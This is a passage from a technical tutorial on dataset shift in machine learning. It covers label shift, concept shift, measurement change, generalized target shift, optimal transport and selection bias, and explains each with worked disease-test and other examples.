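P(Y=1 | x) / P(Y=0 | x) = [P(x | Y=1) / P(x | Y=0)] · [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

The equation holds in each domain, and label shift leaves the factor containing P(x|Y) unchanged. Dividing the target's equation by the source's therefore cancels that factor:

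target odds given x = source odds given x · (target prior odds / source prior odds)

The prior odds are the odds of the class before we look at x. In the disease test from the previous section, they fall from 1 to 1/9. For a patient who tests positive, the source odds of 4.5 become 4.5 · 1/9 = 0.5, which gives the fall in probability from 0.82 to 0.33. For a patient who tests negative, the odds fall from 1/8 to 1/72, and the probability falls from 0.11 to 0.014.

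The correction can reverse a diagnosis. A patient with a positive result is more likely ill than healthy in the source, but more likely healthy in the target. The model's outputs can also be left uncorrected if the threshold is raised to 90%, because a target patient is more likely ill than healthy only when the uncorrected model estimates a risk above that level.

With more than two classes, we multiply each class's probability by P_target(y)/P_source(y) and rescale the results so that they add up to one. The same ratios can serve as importance weights for retraining, by the earlier derivation with X and Y exchanged. In the example, ill patients would get a weight of 0.2 and healthy ones 1.8. Correcting the outputs is usually easier and doesn't rely on weights whose effect fades during training, but it requires accurate source probabilities. The support condition for both methods is that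 every class in the target also appears in the source.

### Finding the new class frequencies without labels

The target's class frequencies are often unknown, but they can be estimated from unlabelled data if only P(Y) has changed. Suppose a test flags 90% of ill people and 20% of healthy people, and 27% of target patients test positive. The disease rate π must then satisfy 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.27, which gives π = 10%. Using the share of positive tests as the disease rate would overestimate it at 27%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends this method to any number of classes and to any classifier with an invertible confusion matrix, the table of how often it assigns each true class to each predicted class. The classifier may otherwise be biased or inaccurate.

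The matrix is not invertible if the test flags ill and healthy people equally often, or, with more classes, if the pattern of predictions for one class is a mixture of the patterns for others. If the matrix is close to non-invertible, small sampling errors cause large errors in the estimate. For example, if the test flagged 25% of ill people and 20% of healthy ones, a sampling error of one percentage point in the share of positives would change the estimated disease rate by 20 points.

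An alternative from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, needs the classifier's probabilities. It starts with the source frequencies as its estimate, corrects the outputs using that estimate, takes the average of the corrected outputs as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimates settle. In the disease example, the estimate falls from 50% to 30% to 22% and eventually approaches 10%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that this works only if the classifier is reasonably accurate, an assumption that later work rarely mentions.

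Both methods rely on P(X|Y) staying the same. If the disease rate stayed at 50% but the test started flagging 40% of healthy people, 65% of all results would be positive, and the equation would wrongly give a disease rate of 64%. González and colleagues found that many estimators that work well under label shift are unreliable under other shifts.

### What unlabelled target data reveal

Unlabelled inputs carry different information under the two shifts. Under covariate shift, they show where the model needs to be accurate. They determine the importance weights and can reveal that the target contains inputs the source never covered. If we already trust our estimate of P(Y|X), they also let us predict the model's error rate in the target. But they contain no information about P(Y|X). Storkey makes this precise for Gaussian processes, a flexible regression method, by showing that adding an input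 without its label doesn't change any prediction.

Under label shift, the inputs also carry information about how P(Y|X) has changed. The distribution of X in the target is a mixture of the stable distributions P(X|Y), with the new class frequencies as proportions:

P_target(x) = Σ P(x|y) · P_target(y)

If those distributions are distinct enough, the mixture reveals the proportions, and the proportions give the corrected P(Y|X).

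The implications of a drop in positive results from 55% to 27% depend on the causal direction. If X caused Y and only P(X) had changed, a positive result would still mean an 82% risk of disease. Because the disease causes the result, the risk is 33%. The inputs alone cannot distinguish these two cases here, although they can sometimes rule out label shift. For example, the test flags at most 90% of any group, so no disease rate could explain 95% of target patients testing positive.

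### Rebalancing as a deliberate label shift

Practitioners often create a label shift on purpose. When one class is very rare, they may discard most cases of the common class before training, because these add little new information. They choose which cases to discard based only on the label, so P(X|Y) stays the same and P(Y) changes by a known amount. Storkey therefore treats rebalancing as a label shift of known size, and the prior-odds correction undoes it.

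Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a hospital trains a model on equal numbers of ill and healthy people. If the model gives a new patient a 90% risk, the predicted odds are 9 to 1. The prior odds of disease were 1 in the training data but are 1/99 among patients, so the corrected odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1/11, which is a risk of about 8%.

Storkey notes that people often skip this step, sometimes because the uncorrected classifier seems to work better. It may make better decisions if missing a case is much worse than raising a false alarm. If the uncorrected model flags everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%, it flags everyone whose real risk is above 1%. That is the right policy if a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. But the ratio of 99 comes from how rare the disease is, not from how harmful it is to miss. It is safer to correct the probabilities first and then set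 the threshold according to how harmful each kind of error is.

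## Concept shift and measurement change, where a mechanism changes

Under concept shift, X causes Y and the mechanism P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. Revised definitions are clear examples. According to *Estimated Change in Prevalence of Hypertension in Nepal*, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80 mm Hg in 2017. A patient has the condition if either number reaches its threshold. The reading (X) determines the diagnosis (Y), so the graph is X → Y, and the new guideline adds an arrow from D to Y.

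A patient with a reading of 135/85 did not have hypertension under the old rule but does under the new one. Paul Muntner and colleagues applied both rules to the same survey of US adults. *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association high blood pressure guideline on Chinese adults* reports that they found a prevalence of 31.9% under the old rule and 45.6% under the new one. A model that reproduced the old rule perfectly would therefore misclassify 13.7% of adults and miss 30% of those who now have the condition. Training it on more data labeled under the old rule would not reduce these errors.

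Some redefinitions change more than a threshold. Butler and colleagues mention sepsis, whose official criteria changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. They also note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

### Why unlabelled inputs cannot reveal concept shift

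Suppose two clinics have patients with the same distribution of blood pressure, but one uses the old rule and the other uses the new one. Their unlabelled readings have the same distribution, and so does anything computed from those readings, including a model's predictions and its confidence in them. An alarm based on the readings that goes off 5% of the time at the first clinic will also go off 5% of the time at the second. The same argument applies to two targets with opposite labels for every input, like the cats and dogs with flipped labels.

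*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on ranking shares, includes a theorem that no detector built from scores of the inputs does better than chance if only P(Y|X) changes. The experiments in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) are consistent with this, since a pure change in P(Y|X) moved none of the label-free warning measures in either of the two domains tested.

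Estimating a model's accuracy is no easier than detecting the shift. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if the source distribution, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift are compatible with just one P_target(Y|X). If two are possible, a classifier could pick, wherever they differ, a label that is likelier under the first. Its accuracy would then be higher under the first than under the second, and which one is true can't be determined from the target inputs.

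In the disease test example from the earlier sections, diagnosing everyone who tests positive as ill and everyone else as healthy is wrong for 15% of source patients. If the share of positive results falls from 55% to 27%, the error rate falls to 13% under covariate shift but rises to 19% under label shift.

Garg and colleagues still propose a method, which estimated accuracy two to four times as precisely as earlier ones on a range of image and text datasets. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's accuracy on the source. The share of target cases above the same threshold is the estimate of accuracy on the target. If P(X) has not changed, the estimate will equal the source accuracy. For the model that reproduces the old blood pressure rule, it would be 100% at the clinic with the new rule, whereas the true accuracy is 86.3% if that clinic's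 patients resemble the surveyed adults.

### Labels from the target and restricted changes

A few target labels can be enough to learn the new P(Y|X) if we know a lot about how it could have changed. If we know the clinic uses one of the two blood pressure rules, the diagnosis of a single patient with a reading of 135/85 is enough to identify which one. A patient with 150/95 doesn't help, because both rules give the same diagnosis. But if the new P(Y|X) could be anything, the source labels are useless and we have to learn it from target labels alone.

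Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, study a case in between. They assume that P(X) is nearly the same in both domains and that the likelier label at each x is the same, although the probabilities may differ. This is reasonable if amateurs labelled the source and experts the target, since amateurs make more mistakes but are usually right. In the best possible error rate, n_S source labels and n_T target labels are then worth about as much as this many target labels, up to constant factors:

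n_S^k + n_T, where k = (2β + d) / (2γβ + d)

Here d is the number of features and β, at most 1, measures how smoothly the target's P(Y|X) varies. The exponent γ measures how informative the source labels are. Where the target probability differs from one half by δ, the source probability must differ from one half by at least a constant times δ^γ. With two features and β = 1, 10,000 source labels help about as much as 10,000 target labels if γ = 1, but only about as much as 460 if γ = 2. The result doesn't cover the blood pressure guideline, because the more likely label changes for everyone between the two thresholds.

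Maity, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning*, allow the likelier label to change but restrict the form of the change:

target log odds given x = source log odds given x + b · T(x)

T(x) is a short list of chosen features and b is a list of unknown coefficients. If T(x) is a constant, this is the prior-odds correction for label shift. If it also includes age, there are two coefficients to learn, far fewer than a new model would need. Maity and colleagues learn the coefficients by logistic regression on the target labels, keeping the source model's log odds fixed. They used the method to predict ten-year mortality among people of Asian ancestry in the UK Biobank, a health database in which most participants have European ancestry, and it was more accurate than standard baselines. The method still needs the support condition.

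Comparing several source environments can also help by showing which parts of P(Y|X) vary between them. To use this in a new target, we have to assume that the parts that were the same in every source will also be the same there.

### Measurement change

Sometimes the world stays the same and only the way we record it changes. In his chapter of the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Storkey calls this domain shift. A quantity x0 that we never observe directly determines the distribution of Y, and we record x = f(x0), where f differs between source and target. The graph is:

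D → x ← x0 → Y

P(Y|x0) is stable, but conditioning on x opens the path from D to Y, so P(Y|x) can change. If f is known and invertible in both domains, we can correct for this by converting x back to x0, but finding f is difficult.

Suppose a model uses body temperatures in degrees Celsius, with a mean of 37.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the source. The target's thermometers record Fahrenheit, and nobody has told us. The target readings have a mean of 98.6 and a standard deviation of 0.9. If we assume that f is an increasing straight line and that the patients are alike, matching the mean and the standard deviation gives the conversion:

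converted reading = 37.0 + 0.5 · (x − 98.6) / 0.9

A reading of 100.4 °F correctly becomes 38.0 °C. But if the target is a ward for infections, where the true temperatures have a mean of 38.0 °C and the same spread, the readings have a mean of 100.4 °F and matching converts 100.4 °F to 37.0 °C. Every patient's temperature comes out one degree too low, so a 38.0 °C fever looks normal. Matching recovers f only if x0 has the same distribution in both domains.

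Even that is not enough if f can be any invertible function. Suppose true temperatures are distributed symmetrically around 37.0 and a faulty device reverses the scale, recording 38 as 36 and 36 as 38. The distribution of the readings does not change, so matching distributions corrects nothing, yet the model now mistakes cold patients for feverish ones. If we know that f is increasing and x0 is continuous, we can rule this out and recover f by matching each percentile of the target to the same percentile of the source. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a similar counterexample for neural networks, in which the learned features have matching distributions and the source error is small, but the classifier fails on the target.

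Storkey's example is gamma correction for photographs, where f raises each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to some power γ. Two photographs of a similar scene needn't line up pixel by pixel, because only the distributions of brightness have to match. If the median is 0.25 in the first and 0.5 in the second, γ must be 1/2. If the second scene is actually brighter, the same calculation removes a real difference.

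Knowing the form of f can make matching unnecessary. Butler and colleagues describe brain recordings in which a drifting reference voltage adds about the same amount to all nearby electrodes. Subtracting one electrode's signal from its neighbour's cancels the drift, whatever its size. In other cases x doesn't contain enough information to recover x0. Butler and colleagues mention models trained on measured body mass index and used where patients report their own. Matching could correct average under-reporting, but it can't identify which patients under-reported.

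### A changed mix of hidden groups

P(Y|X) can also change even if no one's behaviour does. In what Storkey calls source component shift, the data come from several sources (here, subpopulations) whose proportions change. He considers this perhaps the most common form of dataset shift. One of his examples is a furniture store whose advertising works differently on different kinds of customer.

Suppose the store shows an advertisement to a random half of its customers. Among renters, 30% of those who see it buy something, compared with 10% of those who don't. Among homeowners, 5% buy something whether or not they see it. The share of customers who rent then falls from 50% to 20%, and the store doesn't record who rents.

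| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Renters | 50% | 20% |
| Buyers among those who saw the advertisement | 17.5% | 10% |
| Buyers among those who didn't | 7.5% | 6% |
| Apparent effect, in percentage points | 10 | 4 |

The advertisement works on each group exactly as before, but it seems to have lost more than half its effect. P(X) is the same, since half the customers still see it. If we observe only X and Y, this looks like concept shift.

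The remedy is different, though. If the store recorded who rents, it could keep its estimates for each group and update only the proportions. Even without that record, knowing the four purchase rates helps to tell the explanations apart. If the proportion of renters had changed, a purchase rate of 10% among customers who saw the advertisement would imply that 20% are renters, and the rate among those who didn't see it would be 6%. If the advertisement had become less effective instead, that second rate would still be 7.5%. To check, the store needs target labels for both customers who saw the advertisement and those who didn't.

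We can infer the new proportions from the inputs if the groups also differ in X. But Storkey points out that the shift matters less when the groups are easy to tell apart by their inputs. If every value of x occurs in only one group, P(Y|X) at each value is that group's rule and doesn't depend on the proportions.

This example is a mixture component shift, in which each case belongs to one group. In Storkey's mixing component shift, each observation is an average over a population, such as a store's total sales, and the make-up of that population changes. In his factor component shift, a joint distribution is built from several factors that keep their form but change in strength.

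### Partial invariance

Unlabelled data can reveal a change in the label's mechanism if they include an effect of the label. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) builds on this with a method that needs labelled data from several source environments and unlabelled data from the target.

Suppose age influences a disease, and the disease influences a test that flags 90% of ill and 20% of healthy people at any age. The effect of age on the disease differs in the target, and we have no diagnoses there. If 34% of old target patients test positive, their disease rate p must satisfy 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.34, so p is 20%. If 23.5% of young target patients test positive, their rate is 5%. This is the calculation for finding new class frequencies under label shift, done separately for each age.

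For two classes and an effect C of the label, the general formula is:

P_target(Y=1 | x) = [m(x) − g_0(x)] / [g_1(x) − g_0(x)]

Here g_y(x) is the average of C among cases with input x and label y. It is the same in every environment, so labelled source data can supply it. The average of C among all target cases with input x is m(x), which changes but requires no labels. Goddard and Xiang call this split environment-label separation, and write it as

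P_e(Y=y | x) = ρ_y(x, ψ_e(x))

where e is the environment, ρ_y is the invariant part and ψ_e is the part to re-estimate in each environment.

The method doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because it assumes that the mechanism producing C is fixed. As with label shift, the estimates would be wrong if the test had changed. With L classes, the basic method needs L − 1 effects of the label whose mechanisms don't change. The inputs x must include all other direct causes of those effects and exclude anything downstream of the label. The effects must also respond differently enough to the classes for the equations to have a unique solution, which for two classes means that g_0(x) and g_1(x) differ. A hidden cause of the label is a problem only if it also directly influences one of the chosen effects.

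Goddard and Xiang's algorithm searches for the variables that qualify, so we don't need to know them in advance. It compares different choices of effects and inputs, and favors those with a low estimated target error and effects that behave alike across the source environments. It can't check that the effects behave the same way in the target. The number of choices grows exponentially with the number of variables, so larger problems need a partial search.

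In simulations with two classes and one unchanged effect, the method averaged about 95% accuracy, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. The label depended on its causes very differently in the target, with coefficients between −4 and 0 instead of between 1 and 2. The method also beat its competitors with up to six classes. It did less well when only one effect was available, and it then has to assume a logistic form for P(Y|X). The simulated effects all kept their mechanisms, so these results show how the method performs when its main assumption holds.

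The test on real data used a light tunnel, a tabletop device in which sensors measure light from a coloured lamp. The task was to predict the brightness of the lamp's green component, divided into three levels, after training on two of three environments. The neural network version of the method was the most accurate whichever environment was left out. Ordinary neural networks and logistic regression averaged at most about 50% accuracy, and reached only 25% when the medium-brightness environment was left out. But the environments differed in the range from which the experimenters drew the green brightness, and green brightness is the label. This is closer to label shift than to a change in how causes produce a label, and Goddard and Xiang did not compare their method with a label-shift correction.

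## Class frequencies and class features changing together

If Y causes X, a shift can change both mechanisms at once. In generalized target shift, P(Y) and P(X|Y) both differ between source and target, so D has an arrow into each variable, alongside the arrow Y → X:

D → Y, D → X, Y → X

Such a shift may have affected the prostate model in London, where significant cancer was rarer but PSA levels were higher. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) gives the example of COVID-19, after which the symptoms of a known disease could change. Assuming faithfulness, none of P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) is stable, because D points directly into both X and Y.

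### Why the shift needs restrictions

In the disease test example, 27% of target patients test positive, and their diagnoses are unknown. If the test has not changed, 10% of target patients are ill. If the test may have changed too, other combinations of illness rate and test error rates explain the 27% equally well.

| | Same test | Fewer false alarms | More missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 10% | 25% | 20% |
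| Positive among ill people | 90% | 90% | 55% |
| Positive among healthy people | 20% | 6% | 20% |
| All positive results | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Ill among those who test positive | 33% | 83% | 41% |

More unlabelled results would only make the 27% figure more precise. Adding more features doesn't help either if P(X|Y) can be anything. Whatever the target inputs look like, ill and healthy people might both have that distribution, and then any disease rate fits the data.

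When Y causes X, changes in P(Y) and in P(X|Y) both affect P(X), whereas a concept shift does not. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016) argue in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* that a suitable restriction on P(X|Y) may therefore let us separate the two changes.

### Moving and rescaling each class

Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues (2013), in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*, proposed a restriction that still lets every class change. Within each class, each feature may only move along its scale and spread out or contract. For every feature there are then numbers w(y) and b(y) such that

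x_new = w(y) · x + b(y)

has the same distribution among source cases of class y as x has among target cases of that class. This is a location-scale transformation. Each source case also gets the weight β(y) = P_target(y)/P_source(y), as under label shift.

The method looks for values of w, b and β that make the transformed, weighted source inputs match the distribution of the target inputs. It measures the mismatch by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the averages of a rich set of functions of the inputs and is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The search alternates between finding the best class weights with the transformation fixed and improving the transformation with the weights fixed. Finally, the method trains a classifier on the transformed, weighted source cases, which still have their labels.

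An estimate of how the class frequencies and features changed can reproduce the target inputs and still be wrong. Suppose a blood marker has a bell-shaped distribution around 2 in healthy people and an equally wide one around 6 in ill people, and half of the source patients are ill. In the target, 80% of patients have values in a bell-shaped distribution around 3 and 20% in one around 8, both as wide as before. Probably the healthy values rose by 1, the ill values rose by 2 and the disease rate is 20%. But the marker would have the same overall distribution if the healthy values had risen by 6, the ill values had fallen by 3 and the disease rate were 80%.

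A linear-independence condition excludes such alternatives. If the reconstructed inputs match the target, then at every x:

Σ_y [P_new(y) · P_new(x|y) − P_target(y) · P_target(x|y)] = 0

Each bracket is the error for one class. The condition requires that if we add any multiples of P_new(x|y) and P_target(x|y) within each class, the nonzero results for different classes are linearly independent. The errors of different classes then cannot cancel, so every bracket must be zero. Summing a bracket over x gives P_new(y) = P_target(y), and therefore P_new(x|y) = P_target(x|y). The condition fails in the example because, under the wrong explanation, the healthy bracket is 0.2 times the bell around 8 minus 0.8 times the bell around 3, and the ill bracket is the negative of that.

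We can't check the condition without target labels, because it involves P_target(x|y). In practice, preferring small changes helps to choose between explanations, so Gong and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the transformation.

Letting every class change in its own way requires estimating many parameters. With 10 classes and 100 features, a separate w and b for each feature in each class adds 2,000 numbers to estimate, in addition to the class frequencies.

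### Features that stay the same within each class

Some features are too noisy for this, or change in ways that a location-scale transformation can't describe. Gong and colleagues therefore look for conditional invariant components, T(X), instead of trying to correct every feature. Each component is a weighted sum of the original features, and T(X) has the same distribution given Y in both domains. In the graph, D has no arrow into T(X), so classifying from T(X) alone is an ordinary label shift problem.

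Earlier methods looked for components whose marginal distribution is the same in both domains, which goes wrong if the class frequencies change. Suppose class 1 grows from 50% of cases in the source domain to 80% in the target, and a feature is present in 80% of class 1 and 20% of class 2 in both domains. Its overall frequency rises from 50% to 68%, although nothing has changed within either class. Another feature has the same frequencies in the source, but in the target it is present in only 57.5% of class 1 and still 20% of class 2, so its overall frequency stays at 50%. Matching marginal distributions would select the second feature, even though its frequency within class 1 changed.

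Gong and colleagues show this with a toy dataset where P(Y=1) moves from 0.5 to 0.8. The first feature is unchanged within each class, while the second feature's mean in class 1 moves from 3 to 4. Without class weights, the squared MMD between source and target is 0.077 for the first feature and 0.024 for the second, so the second looks more stable. Their method estimates the class frequencies at the same time and gives values of 0.0002 and 0.064, correctly identifying the first as more stable. They also add a term that keeps T(X) informative about the label. In simulations, their method worked well under large changes in the class frequencies, but plain marginal matching did slightly better when the frequencies hardly changed, because estimating them adds some error.

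They tested the method on real data from indoor positioning, where a device's location causes the strength of the WiFi signals it receives. They used a version of the method that also allows location-scale changes in the selected components. The table shows the percentage of positions predicted to within three metres, averaged over three tasks of each kind.

| Method | New time period | New device |
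|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75% | 53% |
| Matching marginal distributions | 84% | 77% |
| Rescaling all features | 87% | 81% |
| Rescaling selected components | 91% | 86% |

A competing method based on surrogate kernels did about as well across time periods (90%) but much worse across devices (69%). Gong and colleagues note that class frequencies barely changed in this dataset, and they attribute most of the gain to the location-scale transformation, so these results provide little evidence about changing class frequencies. Gong and colleagues also tuned the methods on a very small part of the target data, which is impossible without target labels.

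Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extend the idea to neural networks. Their assumption, generalized label shift, is that the network computes a representation Z = g(X) for which

P_source(Z|Y) = P_target(Z|Y)

This is label shift in Z instead of X. Synthetic and real pictures of a car can look very different as long as the network represents them alike. A constant representation also satisfies the equation, so Z has to be useful for classification too. If it is, the source and target error rates of any classifier based on Z provably add up to at most twice its highest error rate on a single source class. For the disease test under label shift, the worst class error is 20%, so the bound is 40%. The actual sum is 15% + 19% = 34%.

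They modify networks that learn to make source and target representations indistinguishable. They weight each source case by the estimated ratio of its class's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source, and they estimate this ratio from the confusion matrix, as under label shift. On four collections of images with fairly balanced classes, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points over one standard method. When they removed 70% of the source images in half of the classes, it rose by 5.6 to 9.3 points. They report the best test accuracy reached at any point during training, which requires target labels, but they did the same for the standard method.

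This approach is circular, because the confusion matrix gives the right class frequencies only if Z already satisfies generalized label shift, but the network uses the estimated frequencies to learn Z. In the blood marker example, a network could match the weighted distributions perfectly and still confuse ill with healthy people. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching is enough if each class occupies its own region of Z and the regions are the same in both domains. Without target labels, this condition is again an assumption. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) shows that, with several sources, the error in the estimated class weights depends on how far the components are from invariance and how close the confusion matrix is to being non-invertible.

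With several sources, one can also restrict how many of them deviate. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) assumes ordinary label shift for most source domains but lets a certain proportion of them be corrupted in any way. (It uses the name generalized label shift for any change in both P(Y) and P(X|Y), so the term needs care.)

### Optimal transport

Optimal transport moves one distribution onto another with the least total movement, typically measured by squared distance. *Optimal transport meets speech* (2026) describes an influential way to use it for adaptation. The method finds such a plan for moving the source inputs onto the target inputs, moves the source cases along with their labels, and trains a classifier on the result.

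Aligning the domains by optimal transport fails if the class frequencies differ. In the blood marker example, half of the source patients are ill, but only 20% of the target patients lie in the upper bell. The transport plan therefore has to move 60% of the ill source patients into the lower bell, where their labels train the classifier to call healthy target patients ill. *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues, 2020) solves this by estimating the target's class frequencies and weighting the source cases to match before aligning the two domains.

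Kirchmeyer, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift*, keep the network's representation fixed and learn a map that moves the source classes onto the target classes. Among the maps that reproduce the target inputs, they choose the one that moves the classes by the smallest total squared distance, weighting every class equally. In the example, the classes move by 1 and 2 under the plausible explanation, for a total of 1² + 2² = 5. Under the implausible one, they move by 6 and 3, for a total of 6² + 3² = 45.

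They prove that the map and the class frequencies are unique and correct under four assumptions. The source classes form separate clusters, the map sends each whole source class to one target class, the correct pairing of classes requires the least transport, and no target class's distribution is a mixture of the others. P(Z|Y) can therefore change, but the classes must not move so far that a wrong pairing requires less transport. If the disease raised the marker in the source and lowered it in the target, the method would pair the classes the wrong way round with high confidence.

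The experiments provide stronger evidence for the whole system than for the map alone. On a task that involved adapting from synthetic to real images with altered class frequencies, average per-class accuracy was 42% without adaptation and 49% with the map. Adding a step that trains the network to make confident and varied predictions on the target raised accuracy to 59%, compared with 55% for the best competing method that didn't know the true frequencies. The competing methods were still less accurate than the full system when the same step was added to them.

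Recent results suggest that estimating the class frequencies is still a serious weakness. *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (2026) compares estimators by how much of the benefit of knowing the true frequencies they recover. On single-cell data where the measurement process had changed, three label-shift estimators recovered 5% to 18% of the benefit, while a nearest-neighbour method recovered 69%. On images of everyday objects, the label-shift estimators recovered 29% to 43%, and the best transport-based estimator recovered 59%. No estimator was best on both datasets. Rough estimates can still be valuable, since moving only 30% of the way from the source frequencies to the true target frequencies gave half of the benefit.

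A related problem arises when the target lacks some of the source's classes. *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction* (2025) samples a new training domain whose class frequencies are close to the target's, and also corrects for differences within the remaining classes.

### Factorizable joint shift

Another approach restricts the ratio between the two joint distributions. Under factorizable joint shift, this ratio is a product of a function of x and a function of y:

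P_target(x, y) = a(x) · b(y) · P_source(x, y)

If b is constant, this is covariate shift, and if a is constant, it is label shift. With two classes, the equation implies that the odds change by the same factor at every x:

target odds given x = c · source odds given x

The factor c is b(1)/b(0). The ratio of the odds at any two inputs therefore stays fixed. The equation has the same form as the correction for label shift, but c need not equal the ratio of the prior odds.

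He et al., who proposed this type of shift, also proposed a method for estimating it from unlabelled target data. If the method worked, practitioners would not have to choose between assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift. But *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) shows that unlabelled data don't determine the shift without further assumptions, and recommends caution with the method. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) explains that with two classes, unlabelled data alone don't narrow down the target class frequencies at all, because some value of c fits any distribution of target inputs and any target class frequencies.

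In the disease test example, the source odds of disease are 4.5 after a positive result and 1/8 after a negative one, and 27% of target results are positive. The target disease rate is 10% if c = 1/9, as under label shift, and 30% if c = 1, as under covariate shift. Other values of c give every other disease rate between 0 and 100%.

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) narrows the possibilities by requiring b(y) to equal P_target(y)/P_source(y). An iterative algorithm, which generalizes the one by Saerens and colleagues to numerical labels, first searches for the label shift that comes closest to explaining the target inputs. If the algorithm converges to a suitable solution, a covariate shift accounts for whatever the label shift doesn't explain. For the disease test, the algorithm again gives 10%, and the label shift explains the target inputs completely. An exact fit isn't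 always possible, and the data can't confirm the assumption about b(y). The algorithm would still give 10% if positive results had become rarer through a covariate shift alone.

### Sparse joint shift

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, allow the label and a few features to change together in any way. Write X_I for those few features and X_R for the rest. Sparse joint shift holds one conditional distribution fixed:

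P_source(X_R | X_I, Y) = P_target(X_R | X_I, Y)

In their example, a company predicts which customers will leave. Over two years, the departure rate rises in some US states and falls in others, but customers' other features keep the same distribution given their state and whether they leave. The earlier example of age, a disease and a test with fixed error rates is also a sparse joint shift, with age as X_I. Sparse joint shift therefore includes some cases in which a feature causes the label and the label's mechanism changes.

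We don't need to know in advance which features shifted. Chen and colleagues prove that the target inputs determine the whole target distribution if, for every small set of features that could have shifted, the remaining features distinguish the classes well enough, in the sense of linear independence. This limits the number of shifted features to at most half of the total, because otherwise two competing explanations might have no stable feature in common. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) interprets a result of this kind as a generalization of the confusion-matrix method for label shift.

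In a simpler version, *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) chooses a set of features Z in advance and assumes that P(Y|Z) changes while the distribution of the remaining features given Y and Z stays the same. When a network learns the features instead, it can be unclear which ones are causes of the label and which are effects. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) shows that treating causes and effects as one group can make even a label shift unidentifiable, because P(Y|features) then changes and there are no target labels to relearn it from. It therefore separates the representation into causes of the label, effects of the label, and other causes of those effects.

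Chen and colleagues use sparse joint shift to estimate how much a model's accuracy changes in the target. They reweight the source inputs to resemble the target inputs, using weights that depend only on the label and a few features. In a simulation with COVID-19 test data, 40% of both young and old people tested positive in the source, compared with 50% of the young and 80% of the old in the target. The marginal distributions of most features changed, but that of age did not, so comparing features one by one would have suggested that features other than age had shifted. The method correctly identified age as the shifted feature and estimated a change in accuracy of 16.7 percentage points, close to the true 15.5. A label-shift method estimated 26.3 points and a covariate-shift method 1.6.

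The sparse method's advantage was smaller on three datasets with real shifts between states or years. Its estimates were typically off by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the two standard methods. On insurance data, its version for discrete features was slightly less accurate than the label-shift method. The label-shift method also did slightly better in simulations where only the class frequencies changed. The sparse method's error tended to grow as more features shifted along with the label.

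## Selection bias, where inclusion in the data depends on the variables

A dataset can misrepresent a population even if no mechanism has changed. In his chapter of the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Storkey mentions estimating drivers' average speed by measuring the cars that pass a fixed point. Suppose half the cars on a motorway travel at 60 km/h and half at 120 km/h. Twice as many fast cars as slow ones pass the point, so the measured average is 100 km/h, although the average of all cars on the road is 90 km/h.

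Selection bias arises when inclusion depends on the variables studied. As before, S is 1 for cases that enter the dataset, the source is P(x, y | S=1), and the target is the whole population. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(x, y | S=1) = P(S=1 | x, y) · P(x, y) / P(S=1)

The divisor is the share of the population that enters the dataset. Storkey and Moreno-Torres and colleagues leave it out, so their source probabilities add up to less than one. Dividing both sides by P(x | S=1) gives the effect on predictions:

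P(y | x, S=1) = [P(S=1 | x, y) / P(S=1 | x)] · P(y | x)

If inclusion doesn't depend on y among cases with the same x, the fraction in brackets is one, so P(Y|X) is the same in the dataset and the population.

### Four kinds of selection

Take 1,000 people from the disease test example, of whom 10% are ill. The test flags 90% of ill and 20% of healthy people. If inclusion depends on neither the disease nor the result, the dataset is a random sample and nothing shifts. The other three datasets in the table come from these rules:

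- Selection on the result (X) includes everyone who tests positive and one in ten of those who test negative.
- Selection on the disease (Y) includes every ill person and one in nine healthy people.
- Selection on both includes everyone whose result matches their true condition and one in ten of the rest.

| | Population | Selected on X | Selected on Y | Selected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 10% | 27% | 50% | 11% |
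| Ill among those who test positive | 33% | 33% | 82% | 83% |
| Positive among ill people | 90% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
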